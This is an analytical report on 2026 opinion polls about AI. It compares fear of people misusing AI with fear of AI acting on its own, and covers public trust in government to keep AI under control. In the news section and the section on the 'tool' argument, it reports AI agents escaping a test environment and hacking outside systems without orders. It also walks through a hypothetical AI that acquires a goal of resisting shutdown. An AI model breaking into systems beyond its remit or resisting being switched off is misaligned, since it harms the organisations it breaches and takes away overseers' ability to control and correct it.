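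CBS News and YouGov asked about each danger separately, so respondents could say they worried about both. CBS reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. The article's text doesn't give the size of the gap. The poll had 2,051 respondents and a published margin of error of 2.5 points, so a gap of about 4 points, or less if people with one worry tend to have the other, would be too large to attribute to chance.

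The two polls found the same order using different methods, which makes the result stronger evidence. YouGov's respondents answer online, while the Quinnipiac University Poll has live callers phone landlines and cell phones. People embarrassed to tell a caller that they fear AI agents could have raised Quinnipiac's score for humans, but not YouGov's.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 33% of Americans chose AI agents as the greater concern, but more may fear them. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Only 48% did not choose humans as the greater concern, so at least 25% chose humans and were also concerned about AI threatening survival. Some of them may have been thinking of people using AI, but others were probably worried about both dangers.

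CBS News found that views on AI did not closely follow age or political party. Expectations about work mattered more, since people who thought AI would take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

Party differences do appear when pollsters ask about the worst outcome. In the October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH. The share was 40% among Democrats, 34% among independents and 24% among Republicans. Far more, 73%, saw a high risk of "AI hacking secure computer systems", including majorities in every party and age group. That phrase could describe a criminal who uses AI to break into a bank's computers or an AI agent that breaks in without orders, so people with different fears could give the same answer.

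### What was in the news

AI agents breaking into computer systems without orders were in the news that summer. In July, OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. Pointer (2026) reports in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that agents from major technology firms also breached the websites of other companies, research institutions and several government agencies. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

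The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that neither OpenAI nor the company it had hacked knew about the July break-in at first. After the September resignation at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, another scientist there, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown.

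Most of these stories were about AI acting on its own. If they affected the two polls, they probably raised worry about AI agents more than worry about human misuse. Misuse still came first, and its lead may have been larger before the summer.

Earlier polls cannot confirm this, because the questions with a trend are broader.

| Question | Earlier results (%) | September 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44 (April 2025), 55 (March 2026) | 53 |
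| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36 (August 2026) | 39 |

The earlier figures in the first row come from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), and the whole rise in that row came before the July break-in. The rise in the second row is small enough to be chance, since the September sample had only 1,277 people. CBS News had polled Americans about AI twice earlier in the year, but on other matters. Its *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* covers the tasks people would hand over to AI, such as proofreading, and CBS News (2026) covers jobs.

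Even a clear rise in general pessimism would not show whether the balance of concern between the two dangers had changed, because fear of AI agents and fear of the people who use them could have grown by the same amount.

### Which people

Quinnipiac's 52% includes everyone who was more concerned about humans, whichever humans they had in mind. Some may have been thinking of foreign governments. CBS News' *New poll shows Americans are worried about AI harm before midterms* reports that a large portion of Americans believe other countries could use AI models to harm humans. Fear of a foreign ruler is concern about a leader, but the 52% would also include people who fear a gang of swindlers, so it doesn't measure concern about leaders alone.

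If Quinnipiac had offered "political leaders using AI" as a separate answer, it might not have come first. Leaders would tie with AI agents only if about 63% of the people who chose humans had leaders in mind (33 divided by 52), and nobody asked them whom they meant. The phrase "harm to humanity" probably made people think of something bigger than fraud, and so of governments, terrorists and large companies more than petty criminals.

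When polls include petty criminals among the options, many people choose them. JL Partners, a polling company, surveyed more than 3,000 Americans between December 2025 and February 2026. *America's AI Fears Exposed* reports that 37% put AI-enabled fraud among their top three concerns about AI, ahead of inaccurate information from chatbots (32%), surveillance (28%), robots lowering human creativity (24%), a lack of transparency from AI companies (19%), the effect on education (19%) and political bias (18%). The safety of children was the number one concern for 14%.

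Fraud may rank so high because it is already happening. By the FBI's count, Americans lost nearly $900 million to AI-related crime in a year, more than two thirds of it through fake investment schemes. Surveillance is the concern closest to fear of bad rulers, but employers and shops can also spy on people. None of these published results concerns AI escaping human control, so the survey can help divide the category of "humans" into specific concerns but provides no comparison with runaway AI.

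A smaller study comes closer to a direct comparison, because the same people rated rulers who misuse AI and AI that takes control on the same scale. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes the study, which was run by Clearer Thinking, a website that runs psychological studies. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated 16 possible concerns about AI, one at a time and in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The table shows the concerns most relevant to the two fears, with their rank by average score. The last column is an interpretation of the study's definitions.

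| Rank | Concern | Who would do the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation, including faked videos | Mostly propagandists and other people who spread it |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation of individuals | Fraudsters and marketers |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | Regimes or other powerful bodies |
| 5 | Concentration of power | A few people, companies or governments |
| 6 | Autonomous weapons | Whoever deploys them, or the weapons themselves |
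| 7 | Ceding more and more control to AI | Nobody in particular |
| 13 | Superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) | The AI system, or whoever controls it |

Job elimination came fourth, and the suffering of AI systems came last. The top three scored higher than everything from fifth place down, and their 95% intervals did not overlap with those of the lower-ranked items. So these participants were more concerned about rulers using AI to control people than about humans ceding control to AI or about superintelligence. Concentration of power also ranked above ceding control, but both are in a broad middle group whose order is not reliable.

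This is the best evidence from these surveys that people fear bad leaders with AI more than they fear AI itself, but it has several weaknesses. The participants were 403 volunteers from Clearer Thinking's own recruitment platform, and they answered months before the break-ins of 2026. The definition of "authoritarian control" requires bad intent, so it excludes leaders who misuse AI through incompetence. It includes "powerful entities" of any kind, which could mean companies. It also leaves out everything a bad leader can do without AI, so the result probably understates the fear of bad leaders in general.

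The items about AI acting on its own don't exactly describe runaway AI either. "Ceding control" means that people gradually hand decisions to machines, as when software picks which advertisements to run, and they might still be able to take those decisions back. The superintelligence item is closer, because it describes an AI system that gains the power to shape civilisation. But about half the participants read a longer description that began with a case of misuse, in which one person used a superintelligence to control the world. The question of whether anyone could control the superintelligence came only after that.

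The longer descriptions don't seem to have made much difference. Across all the concerns, people who read them scored 0.14 points higher than people who read one sentence, which could be chance. The effect on a single concern could still be larger.

Superintelligence ranked thirteenth, but its average was still above 2, which stood for "somewhat concerned". The average correlation between two concerns was 0.48, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. People who worry about swindlers using AI tend to worry about superintelligence too, so a poll that makes them choose, as Quinnipiac's did, makes the public look more divided than it is.

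Like CBS News, Clearer Thinking found little sign of a political divide. Conservatives were slightly less concerned about inequality and discrimination caused by AI, but political views had no meaningful connection with the other 14 concerns. Age had no meaningful connection with any of the 16. People who called themselves spiritual were somewhat more concerned about superintelligence and autonomous weapons.

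Interviews can also leave it unclear whether people have human misuse or runaway AI in mind, because the answers still need sorting into categories. In April 2026, YouGov had an AI interviewer ask 1,184 American volunteers what they would tell the leaders of the biggest AI companies. One in five raised "long term existential risk". Although YouGov had another category for misuse, this one included both AI escaping human control and AI that people turn into a weapon, so the 20% cannot be read as the share who brought up runaway AI.

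### The argument that AI is only a tool

Some people who think humans are the greater danger go further and say that AI is not a separate danger at all. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system has no goals except the ones people give it.
2. Any harm it does therefore goes back to a human decision to use it badly, build it carelessly or connect it to something dangerous.
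3. The danger lies with whoever makes that decision, and the AI system is only the means.
4. So people should fear bad and careless humans, above all powerful ones, and not AI.

The first premise fits chatbots fairly well, since a chatbot waits for a question and answers it. It fits agents less well. An agent acts by itself and could do anything a person can do on a computer (Fortune, 2026). In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a controlled test, though nobody had asked them to. The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) explains more generally that an AI system may solve the problem people gave it in a way they would never accept, such as hacking into a company that has the answers.

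A defender of the premise can reply that those agents were still working on a task people had set. On this view, they were a faulty tool, like a car whose brakes fail, and OpenAI was responsible for the fault. This reasonably describes the July break-in, which did relatively little harm.

An AI system is harder to describe as someone's tool if it acquires a goal nobody gave it. Clearer Thinking's description of superintelligence shows how this could happen. Suppose that someone tells a very capable AI system to make as much money as possible. It would make less money if somebody switched it off, so it also acquires the goal of preventing that. The owner never asked for this second goal, and if the system resisted being switched off and couldn't be stopped, it would no longer be anyone's tool.

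It is still unclear whether real systems will behave like this. Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, takes the possibility seriously but says there is a lot of uncertainty about how such a catastrophe could happen. Nate Soares, an AI researcher quoted in The Star, sees the summer's hacks as early evidence of such behavior. He argues that the agents took internet access because it was useful to them, and that later ones might take energy or computing power. One set of hacks cannot show that later agents will do so, but it is evidence against the idea that AI systems do only what people ask.

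The second premise can still be true. Whoever built the runaway system or rushed it into service shares the blame, like the minister who connects AI to missiles against all advice. But knowing who is to blame doesn't make the system any easier to stop, just as punishing a technician who carelessly let a virus escape from a laboratory won't end the epidemic.

The third premise has the same problem. Governments can deter a human who misuses AI, or cut off that person's access to it, but neither measure works once an AI system is acting against everyone's wishes. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, draws a similar line between misuse and "accident", its term for a takeover by an AI system that seeks power. Its examples of misuse include people using obedient AI systems to fight a war that causes extinction, so it does not treat misuse as the milder danger. Some cases fit both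 categories. A terrorist could deliberately release an agent that nobody can control, and a respondent who feared that would have had trouble answering Quinnipiac's question.

Polls can show whether people believe these premises, though not whether the premises are true. Most Americans seem to reject the first one. In the CBS News poll, a majority worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, which makes little sense if AI has no goals of its own and does only what it is told. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a poll by The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Many of them presumably think AI might escape that control, though some may only want a person, such as a doctor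 or a judge, to make the final decision.

One man YouGov interviewed gave a more careful version of the tool argument, in that he wanted AI to remain a tool but did not assume it would. "Keeping AI as a tool helps ensure humans stay in control of outcomes," he said.

None of these polls included a question about who is responsible when an AI system does harm, so they aren't evidence for or against the second and third premises. Quinnipiac's 52% is some evidence for the conclusion, but those respondents were comparing two dangers, and a person can think humans are the greater danger without thinking AI is harmless. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought safety more important than staying at the forefront of AI. Even if the two groups overlapped as little as possible,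 more than three in five of the people who were more worried about humans also thought safety more important.

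## Whom the public trusts to keep AI under control

Most Americans want their government to keep AI under human control, but few trust the politicians who would have to do it. The best evidence for both comes from a September 2026 poll by The Associated Press and NORC, in which about 8 in 10 adults gave human control high priority. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that the poll surveyed 2,140 adults from NORC's probability panel between September 24 and 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

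Among these adults, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more than the Republican Party to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more and 39% trusted neither. Nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally, according to the Los Angeles Times. In addition, 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI. Based on the published margin of error, the gap between the parties has a margin of about 3.8 points, so the Democrats' two-point lead could easily be due to chance. The lead of "neither" over each party is far too large to be due to chance.

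Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly 3 in 10 of each group trusted neither party. Both groups supported keeping AI under human control about equally, but more Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%) thought AI was developing too fast.

### "Neither" as an answer

Six months earlier, NBC News (2026) had asked 1,000 registered voters which party would do a better job on each of eight issues. On AI, 19% chose the Democrats, 20% chose the Republicans, 24% thought the parties were about the same and 33% said neither would do a good job. On the other seven issues, the share answering "neither" was about half that or less, ranging from 9% for protecting constitutional rights to 17% for healthcare.

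Some respondents may have been guessing about parties they had hardly heard from on the subject. Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) reports that Bill McInturff, a Republican whose firm helped run the survey, called the issue "up for grabs". Trump's 67% disapproval is harder to explain as guessing, because he has already made decisions about AI as president.

The rise from 33% to 39% does not show that trust in the parties fell between March and September, because NBC News asked registered voters who would do a better job, while NORC asked adults in general about trust. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that on a third version of the question, asked in early October, the Democrats had a small advantage but many people trusted neither party or were unsure.

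Distrust of both parties almost disappears when pollsters don't offer it as an answer. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports that in an April 2026 poll of 1,001 registered voters, 51% said the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said the Republicans would. Only about 3% gave any other answer, though seven weeks earlier a third of the voters in NBC's poll had rejected both parties. Voters who chose a party in the Fox poll may only have distrusted it less than the other, so the result doesn't show that nearly all voters trust a party on AI.

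People are also more willing to choose between two politicians than between two parties. In a survey for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump on AI regulation. This 65-point gap was the narrowest among the eight policy areas in the survey.

### Too little regulation, and little confidence in more

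The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg center asked Americans twice in 2026 whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. It surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, using a probability panel both times. The table shows the share who answered "too little", according to the center's topline report.

| Group | February–March (%) | June–July (%) |
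|---|---|---|
| All adults | 65 | 68 |
| Democrats | 77 | 80 |
| Independents | 61 | 61 |
| Republicans | 53 | 58 |

The overall rise was 2.5 points before rounding (95% interval −2.1 to 7.2), so opinion may not have changed at all. Most respondents took part both times, and the change in their answers was no clearer (a rise of 3.4 points, interval −0.3 to 7.1). Both surveys ended before the resignation at Anthropic in September. The center's first announcement put the spring figure for independents at 72% instead of 61%, apparently because it defined the group differently. Each wave included only about 160 independents, so neither figure is precise.

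People who say the government has done "too little" may or may not think it could do better if it tried. Fox News has asked about that since April 2023, when it polled 1,004 registered voters. In that poll, 76% said it was very or somewhat important for the federal government to regulate AI, but only 39% had a great deal of confidence, or some, that it could do so properly. Daron Shaw, one of the pollsters, thought the result probably reflected opinion of the technology as well as of the country's leaders.

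Total confidence has barely changed since. It was 38% in June 2025, when Fox News found that 62% lacked confidence, and 36% in January 2026 (Fox News, 2026). But Democrats' confidence fell from 50% in 2023, when Joe Biden was president, to 30% in 2025, under Donald Trump, while Republicans' confidence rose from 31% to 52%. People's answers about "the government" and AI therefore seem to depend largely on who is running it, so the question also measures feelings about leaders.

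### How one fear can contain the other

A person may fear runaway AI because they expect leaders to fail at restraining it. The expected harm comes at the end of a chain:

dangerous system → failed oversight → harm

In a runaway AI scenario, a company builds a system that could escape control, the people who should have stopped or restrained it don't, and the system does damage. Most survey questions cover only part of this sequence. A question in Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, a poll of 1,004 registered voters around the start of March 2026, covers more of it. In that poll, 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans.

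| Part of the chain | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous system | Is AI developing too fast? (Labow) | 64% said yes |
| Failed oversight, so far | Has the government done too little to regulate AI? (Annenberg center, summer 2026) | 68% said yes |
| Failed oversight, in future | Can the government properly regulate AI? (Fox News, January 2026) | 63% lacked confidence |
| Dangerous system and failed oversight | Will AI take control of humans? (Fox News, March 2026) | 52% were extremely or very concerned |
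| The whole chain | Is there a high risk of human extinction from AI? (The Pulse of NH, October 2026) | 33% said yes |

The first row fits only loosely, because someone can think AI is moving too fast for schools or truck drivers without expecting a dangerous system. The table leaves out how important people think human control is, because that measures what they want done about the second link, and they can want it done whether or not they expect it to happen.

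The questions on oversight don't separate incompetence from bad intent either. Officials might fail because they don't understand AI, or because they do favours for the companies that build it. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, seemed to suspect both when she told The Associated Press that people in Washington are "weak on doing anything for anyone but themselves". Suspicion of favouritism is common. In the NBC News poll, 84% of the 625 voters asked agreed that the very rich and powerful are above the law and look out for each other.

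How much a person fears AI can depend on how much he trusts his leaders. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a man sees a 50% chance that a company will build a system capable of escaping control, a 60% chance that oversight would then fail, and a 50% chance that this failure would lead to catastrophe. Multiplying the three gives a 15% chance of catastrophe. If a government he trusts then takes office and he lowers the chance of failed oversight to 20%, the chance of catastrophe falls to 5%, although he has not changed his mind about the technology.

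Polls that treat the two fears as rivals run into trouble when one fear is the reason for the other. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 40 fear that AI will escape control because leaders fail to restrain it, 20 fear bad leaders for reasons unconnected with AI, 10 fear that AI will escape however good the leaders are, and 30 fear neither. The table shows the results a pollster could get from this group.

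| Question | Bad leaders | Runaway AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rate each fear separately | 60 | 50 |
| Choose one; the 40 split evenly | 40 | 30 |
| Choose one; the 40 name the culprit | 60 | 10 |
| Choose one; the 40 name the machine | 20 | 50 |

When surveys ask people to rate their concern about bad leaders and runaway AI separately, a worry that involves both is counted twice. When surveys make people choose between the two, that worry is either split between them or counted entirely under one. Quinnipiac's question, which offered a choice between humans using AI and AI agents, has a milder form of this weakness because it gave people worried about negligent regulators no obvious option.

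A pollster could avoid the problem by asking, in order, whether companies will build such a system, whether the government would stop it if they did, and how bad the result would be if nobody stopped it.

### Whether distrustful people fear AI more

If fear of runaway AI is partly fear of failed oversight, people who distrust the government should be more afraid of runaway AI than people who trust the government. The published results of these polls don't compare these two groups, so the size of the link is unknown and even its direction is uncertain. The results do allow a rough comparison between political groups.

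| Period | Group with less faith in government on AI | Group more worried about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Trump voters | Trump voters |
| Early 2026 | Voters outside Trump's MAGA movement | MAGA supporters |
| Autumn 2026 | Democrats | Democrats |

In spring 2023, 28% of Trump voters and 51% of Biden voters had some confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. A few weeks later, in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults, 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters said AI threatened humanity (Gizmodo, *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds*). Trump voters had less confidence in the government and were more likely to see AI as a threat, as the argument predicts.

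By early 2026 this pattern no longer held. MAGA supporters had gained a government they trusted, and in January they were among the most confident groups, at 57% compared with 36% of all voters. Yet in March, 61% of them were extremely or very concerned that AI would take control of humans, nine points more than voters in general.

By the autumn, Democrats were again the most likely to say AI was regulated too little. They were also more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction from AI. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

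The wording could account for some of the reversal, since "take control of humans" and "extinction" are different outcomes. Trump has also called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH, so people who trust him may worry less because they believe him about the danger, whatever they think of his ability to regulate AI.

Comparing groups can also mislead readers about individuals. For example, Republicans could be more afraid than Democrats on average even if, within each party, the people who trust government least are the most afraid.

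The spring survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center comes closest to providing individual-level evidence. Among people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative, 83% thought the government had done too little to regulate it. The share was 57% among those who expected equal good and harm, and 43% among those who expected a very positive effect. The 40-point gap between the extremes is clearly real, though it has a margin of error of roughly 14 points because the last group contained only about 90 people.

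That gap links pessimism about AI with dissatisfaction over regulation, but it doesn't establish a link between fear of runaway AI and distrust of the government. Someone may be pessimistic about AI because they lost their job to software. And a person can trust the government completely and still think it has done too little so far, because they see more to regulate than an optimist does.

NORC asked the same people about human control and party trust, so a researcher with the individual answers could check whether the two are related. A better test would be an experiment in which pollsters tell a random half of respondents about an independent agency with the power to shut down dangerous AI systems, then ask everyone how much they fear losing control of AI. If those told about the agency were less afraid than the rest, part of the fear must come from expecting oversight to fail.

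### Wanting regulation from a distrusted government

Many of the people who want the government to control AI do not trust it to do so. In the 2023 Fox News poll, 76% of voters called federal regulation important and 59% were not confident that the government could do it properly. These figures add up to 135%, so at least 35% of voters must have held both views. By the same reasoning, at least about 47% of adults in the AP-NORC poll both wanted the government to prioritise human control and disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

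Wanting the government to regulate AI is consistent with not trusting it to do so, because the first view is about what the government should do and the second is about what it has done or is likely to do. For some people, the distrust may even come from wanting regulation. Stewart, the teacher, disapproved of Trump on AI because she wanted the government to do more. She complained that there was "no handling of the issue" because the government was letting companies do as they liked.

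People also lack an alternative to government that they trust more. In Ipsos' *Few Americans trust the companies developing AI systems to do so responsibly* (2023), 83% did not trust the companies and 15% did. That survey is old, but Gallup (2026) reports that most Americans still have little or no trust in how businesses use AI, and that this trust has declined. Someone who expects government to control AI badly might still prefer it to companies that supervise themselves.

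"Government" can also mean civil servants and technical experts, whom people may trust more than politicians. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans who should decide how it develops. Their top choices were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies fourth. The institute has an interest in that result, but the result is consistent with Quinnipiac's September poll, in which 86% supported independent safety standards.

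The AI industry did better in a Fox News poll that offered a different list of answers. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025, 28% of registered voters wanted the industry itself to oversee AI, 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry came first only because support for government oversight was split among three answers, which together drew 61%. About one voter in ten wanted no regulation. None of the reported answers was a regulatory agency or a scientific body, so people who would have preferred one had to choose politicians or the industry instead.

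*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 54% of voters thought the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, 51% said the same of the federal government and 39% of the states. Voters could give responsibility to more than one body. In the same poll, 77% called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Voters who give the industry responsibility don't necessarily trust it, since they might think that whoever builds a dangerous system has a duty to make it safe and still want the government to check.

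## Whether people would rather be governed by a machine than by politicians

Someone who trusts neither party to handle AI could still prefer AI to politicians. If people feared bad leaders more than machines, pollsters should find at least some who would rather be governed by AI. Several surveys seem to have found such people, and one reported that they were a majority.

### Seats in parliament for an algorithm

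*European Tech Insights 2021* (2021) presents a survey by the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain. In January 2021 the centre surveyed 2,769 adults in nine European countries, the United States and China. It asked how they would feel about cutting the number of parliamentarians in their country and giving the seats to an AI algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". Across the European countries, 51% were in favour (16% strongly and 35% somewhat).

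Support reached 75% in China. In Europe it was highest among people aged 25 to 34, at over 60%, while most people over 55 were opposed. The table gives figures for the other countries, along with the share of people who would rather have AI than a human decide on their welfare payments.

| Country | Give some seats to an algorithm (%) | Let AI decide on my welfare payments (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 66 | 41 |
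| Italy | 59 | 37 |
| Estonia | 56 | 37 |
| Poland | 55 | 31 |
| France | 52 | 24 |
| Sweden | 47 | 32 |
| Germany | 46 | 24 |
| Netherlands | 44 | 22 |
| United States | 40 | 30 |
| United Kingdom | 31 | 22 |

The sample averages about 250 people per country. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 6 points, and these were volunteers from online panels. Spain and Italy were clearly in favour, and Britain and the United States clearly against, but the other six countries had no clear majority either way. The European figure of 51%, apparently a plain average of the nine countries, is too close to half to establish a majority.

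The wording probably produced much of the support. Someone who only wanted a smaller parliament had a reason to say yes. The question also promised that the algorithm would maximise the respondent's interests, which removed most of the reason to fear it. Respondents were comparing the politicians they had with a machine that works perfectly, not with runaway AI. They also had no "I don't know" option, an answer that 41% of Europeans chose when the centre asked whether Europe should side with the United States or China.

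The welfare question is a useful check because the same people answered it. It began by claiming that AI is often more accurate than humans, which should have made people favour AI, but 70% of Europeans still preferred a human. Perhaps they objected less to civil servants than to politicians. This would fit with their choice of ending corruption as the most important step towards restoring their belief in democracy, though they put electing a strong leader last. Or perhaps a decision about their own benefits seemed more real to them than an algorithm in parliament.

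An earlier edition of IE University's survey, from 2019, asked about something closer to government by AI. One in four people in eight European countries said they would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country. The two editions covered different countries, so the difference between 25% and 51% may not be due entirely to how much power AI would have.

### Trusting a chatbot

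The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, runs the Global Dialogues, online sessions in which about 1,000 people from some 70 countries answer questions and vote on one another's answers. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58% of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. Participants rated each separately, so the project's *How the World Lives with AI* misdescribes the result when it reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives.

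The share who trusted a chatbot but not officials was between 30% and 58%, depending on how many people trusted both. The headline could still be right if many of those who trusted both, or neither, trusted the chatbot more, but the published percentages don't show whether they did.

Only family doctors and public research institutions scored higher than chatbots among these participants, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*. The 58% comes from a single round, though, and the project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* gives 50% for three rounds of 2025 combined.

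Trusting a chatbot to act in one's interests is also very different from wanting it to rule. A chatbot that helps a tenant write to a landlord has to consider only the tenant, and the tenant can ignore its advice. A member of parliament has to weigh the tenant against the landlord and can vote for laws that bind them both. When the project asked directly whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than government representatives, 37% agreed. (The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* gives 58% for almost the same statement, apparently by confusing it with the trust figure.)

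In the ninth round of the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, held in 2026 with 1,103 people from 69 countries, 36.6% thought AI could make better decisions than elected representatives, but only 3.7% chose an AI deciding on their behalf as the best way to handle community decisions. So at least about nine in ten of those who thought AI could decide better must have wanted some other arrangement.

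Human deputies were not popular either. Only 8.4% wanted a person to decide for them. About half (49.7%) wanted an AI to help them understand the issues but leave the decision to them. Nearly two-thirds (65.8%) said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than humans. Many participants seem to have wanted more say themselves. Almost half said one of the main things keeping them out of community decisions was that their view would not change anything.

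The participants came from Prolific, and two thirds of them were under 35. Younger Europeans were more open to an algorithm in parliament, so this sample should, if anything, overstate support for government by AI. That makes the 3.7% stronger evidence that support is low, although people might answer differently about a national government than about their community.

### Using AI without putting it in charge

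Many more Americans now use AI, but very few want it to have the final say. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* presents the latest results from the National AI Opinion Monitor, based on a survey of 5,154 adults between July 5 and August 1, 2026. The sample was not random, but the researchers weighted it to match the population. Among respondents, 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024.

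The researchers asked about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. For each decision, fewer than one in ten people would let AI make the final call without human supervision, and between 45% and 54% wanted no AI at all. Others would accept AI as an assistant, including 26% for parole and 34% for hiring. For hiring, that 34% and the 45% or more who wanted no AI add up to at least 79% who wanted a human to make the final decision.

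These results contradict the European ones less than they seem to. Of the five cases, only parole is clearly a government decision, and in none was the alternative to AI a politician. People can want a manager to read their job applications and still prefer being governed by an algorithm to being governed by politicians.

In the same monitor, the share of Democrats with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% between late 2024 and August 2026, as the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. Among Republicans it rose from 45% to 56%. If distrust of the people in power pushed voters towards machines, Democrats' confidence should have risen. They may have come to associate AI with the new administration and extended their distrust of its leaders to AI.

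### A share of power or all of it

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of participants would approve of a system that gave AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) covers a more extreme proposal, taking power away from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI system control the majority of policy decisions. In a poll of 1,496 likely American voters under 40, 41% were in favour and 49% against.

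| Survey | What AI would get | In favour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 study cited in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* | A quarter of the weight in decisions | over 60 |
| Center for the Governance of Change, Europe, 2021 | Some seats in parliament | 51 |
| Rasmussen Reports, Americans under 40, 2025 | Control of most policy decisions | 41 |
| IE University, Europe, 2019 | Important decisions about running the country | 25 |
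| Rutgers, United States, 2026 | The final call on jobs, loans, parole and similar matters | under 10 |
| Collective Intelligence Project, 69 countries, 2026 | Community decisions on people's behalf | 4 |

Support tends to be high where humans keep most of the control and low where AI makes the final decisions, although the surveys differ in many other ways. The exception is the Rasmussen poll, in which two in five young voters would give AI most of the power.

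Protest probably explains part of that. Just before describing the proposal, the pollsters told respondents that many Americans were unhappy with the effectiveness of officials and politicians. StoppingSocialism.com, a campaigning website, co-sponsored the poll. Support also barely fell as the proposals became more extreme. 36% would let AI determine individual rights, including free speech, and 35% would give it control of the world's largest militaries. About a third of young voters may really want all this, but some were probably expressing discontent or agreeing with each proposal regardless of its content.

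### A judge against an algorithm

Experiments can separate a preference for humans from a belief that humans do the job better. Bansak and Paulson (2024) recruited about 9,000 American volunteers for *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*. Roughly half considered who should decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail, and the rest considered who should approve bank loans. Each person saw ten pairs of decision-makers and chose one from each pair. Some people saw only humans, others saw only algorithms, and about a third always chose between a human and an algorithm.

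In the jail scenario, Bansak and Paulson gave three figures for each judge or algorithm: a crime rate for defendants released by mistake, and the percentages of white and of minority defendants wrongly held in jail. They drew these figures at random from the same ranges for judges and algorithms, so neither performed better on average. If people chose judges more often, it had to be because the judges were human.

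People slightly preferred human decision-makers to algorithms. The 1,567 participants who compared judges with algorithms chose the judge 53.8% of the time and the algorithm 46.2%, a gap of 7.6 points. For loans, people chose bank managers over algorithms by 4.3 points. Both gaps were too large to be explained by sampling error. But a majority would choose the algorithm over an otherwise identical judge if its decisions led to a crime rate 8 points lower.

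Choices also varied with participants' beliefs and party. About 40% believed that in real life humans are both fairer than algorithms and better at keeping crime down, and they chose the judge 63% of the time. The 33% who believed the opposite chose the algorithm 56% of the time. Some people may therefore have doubted the figures they were shown and relied on their existing beliefs. Republicans preferred the judge by 12.7 points and Democrats by 4.5.

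This is good evidence that people can set aside a modest preference for humans when the human does a worse job. By the same logic, someone with a low enough opinion of politicians might choose a machine. But judges, unlike politicians, apply laws that other people make, and the experiment didn't cover who controls the algorithm or whether a defendant can challenge its decisions.

Europeans objected more to AI making policy alone than to AI making it with people. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) describes an online experiment that measured how people judged the legitimacy of different ways of making European Union policy. Participants rated decisions by algorithms alone worst on democratic input, process and results. They rated decisions made by humans and algorithms together as highly as the existing arrangements on process and results, but considered the existing arrangements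 the most democratic.

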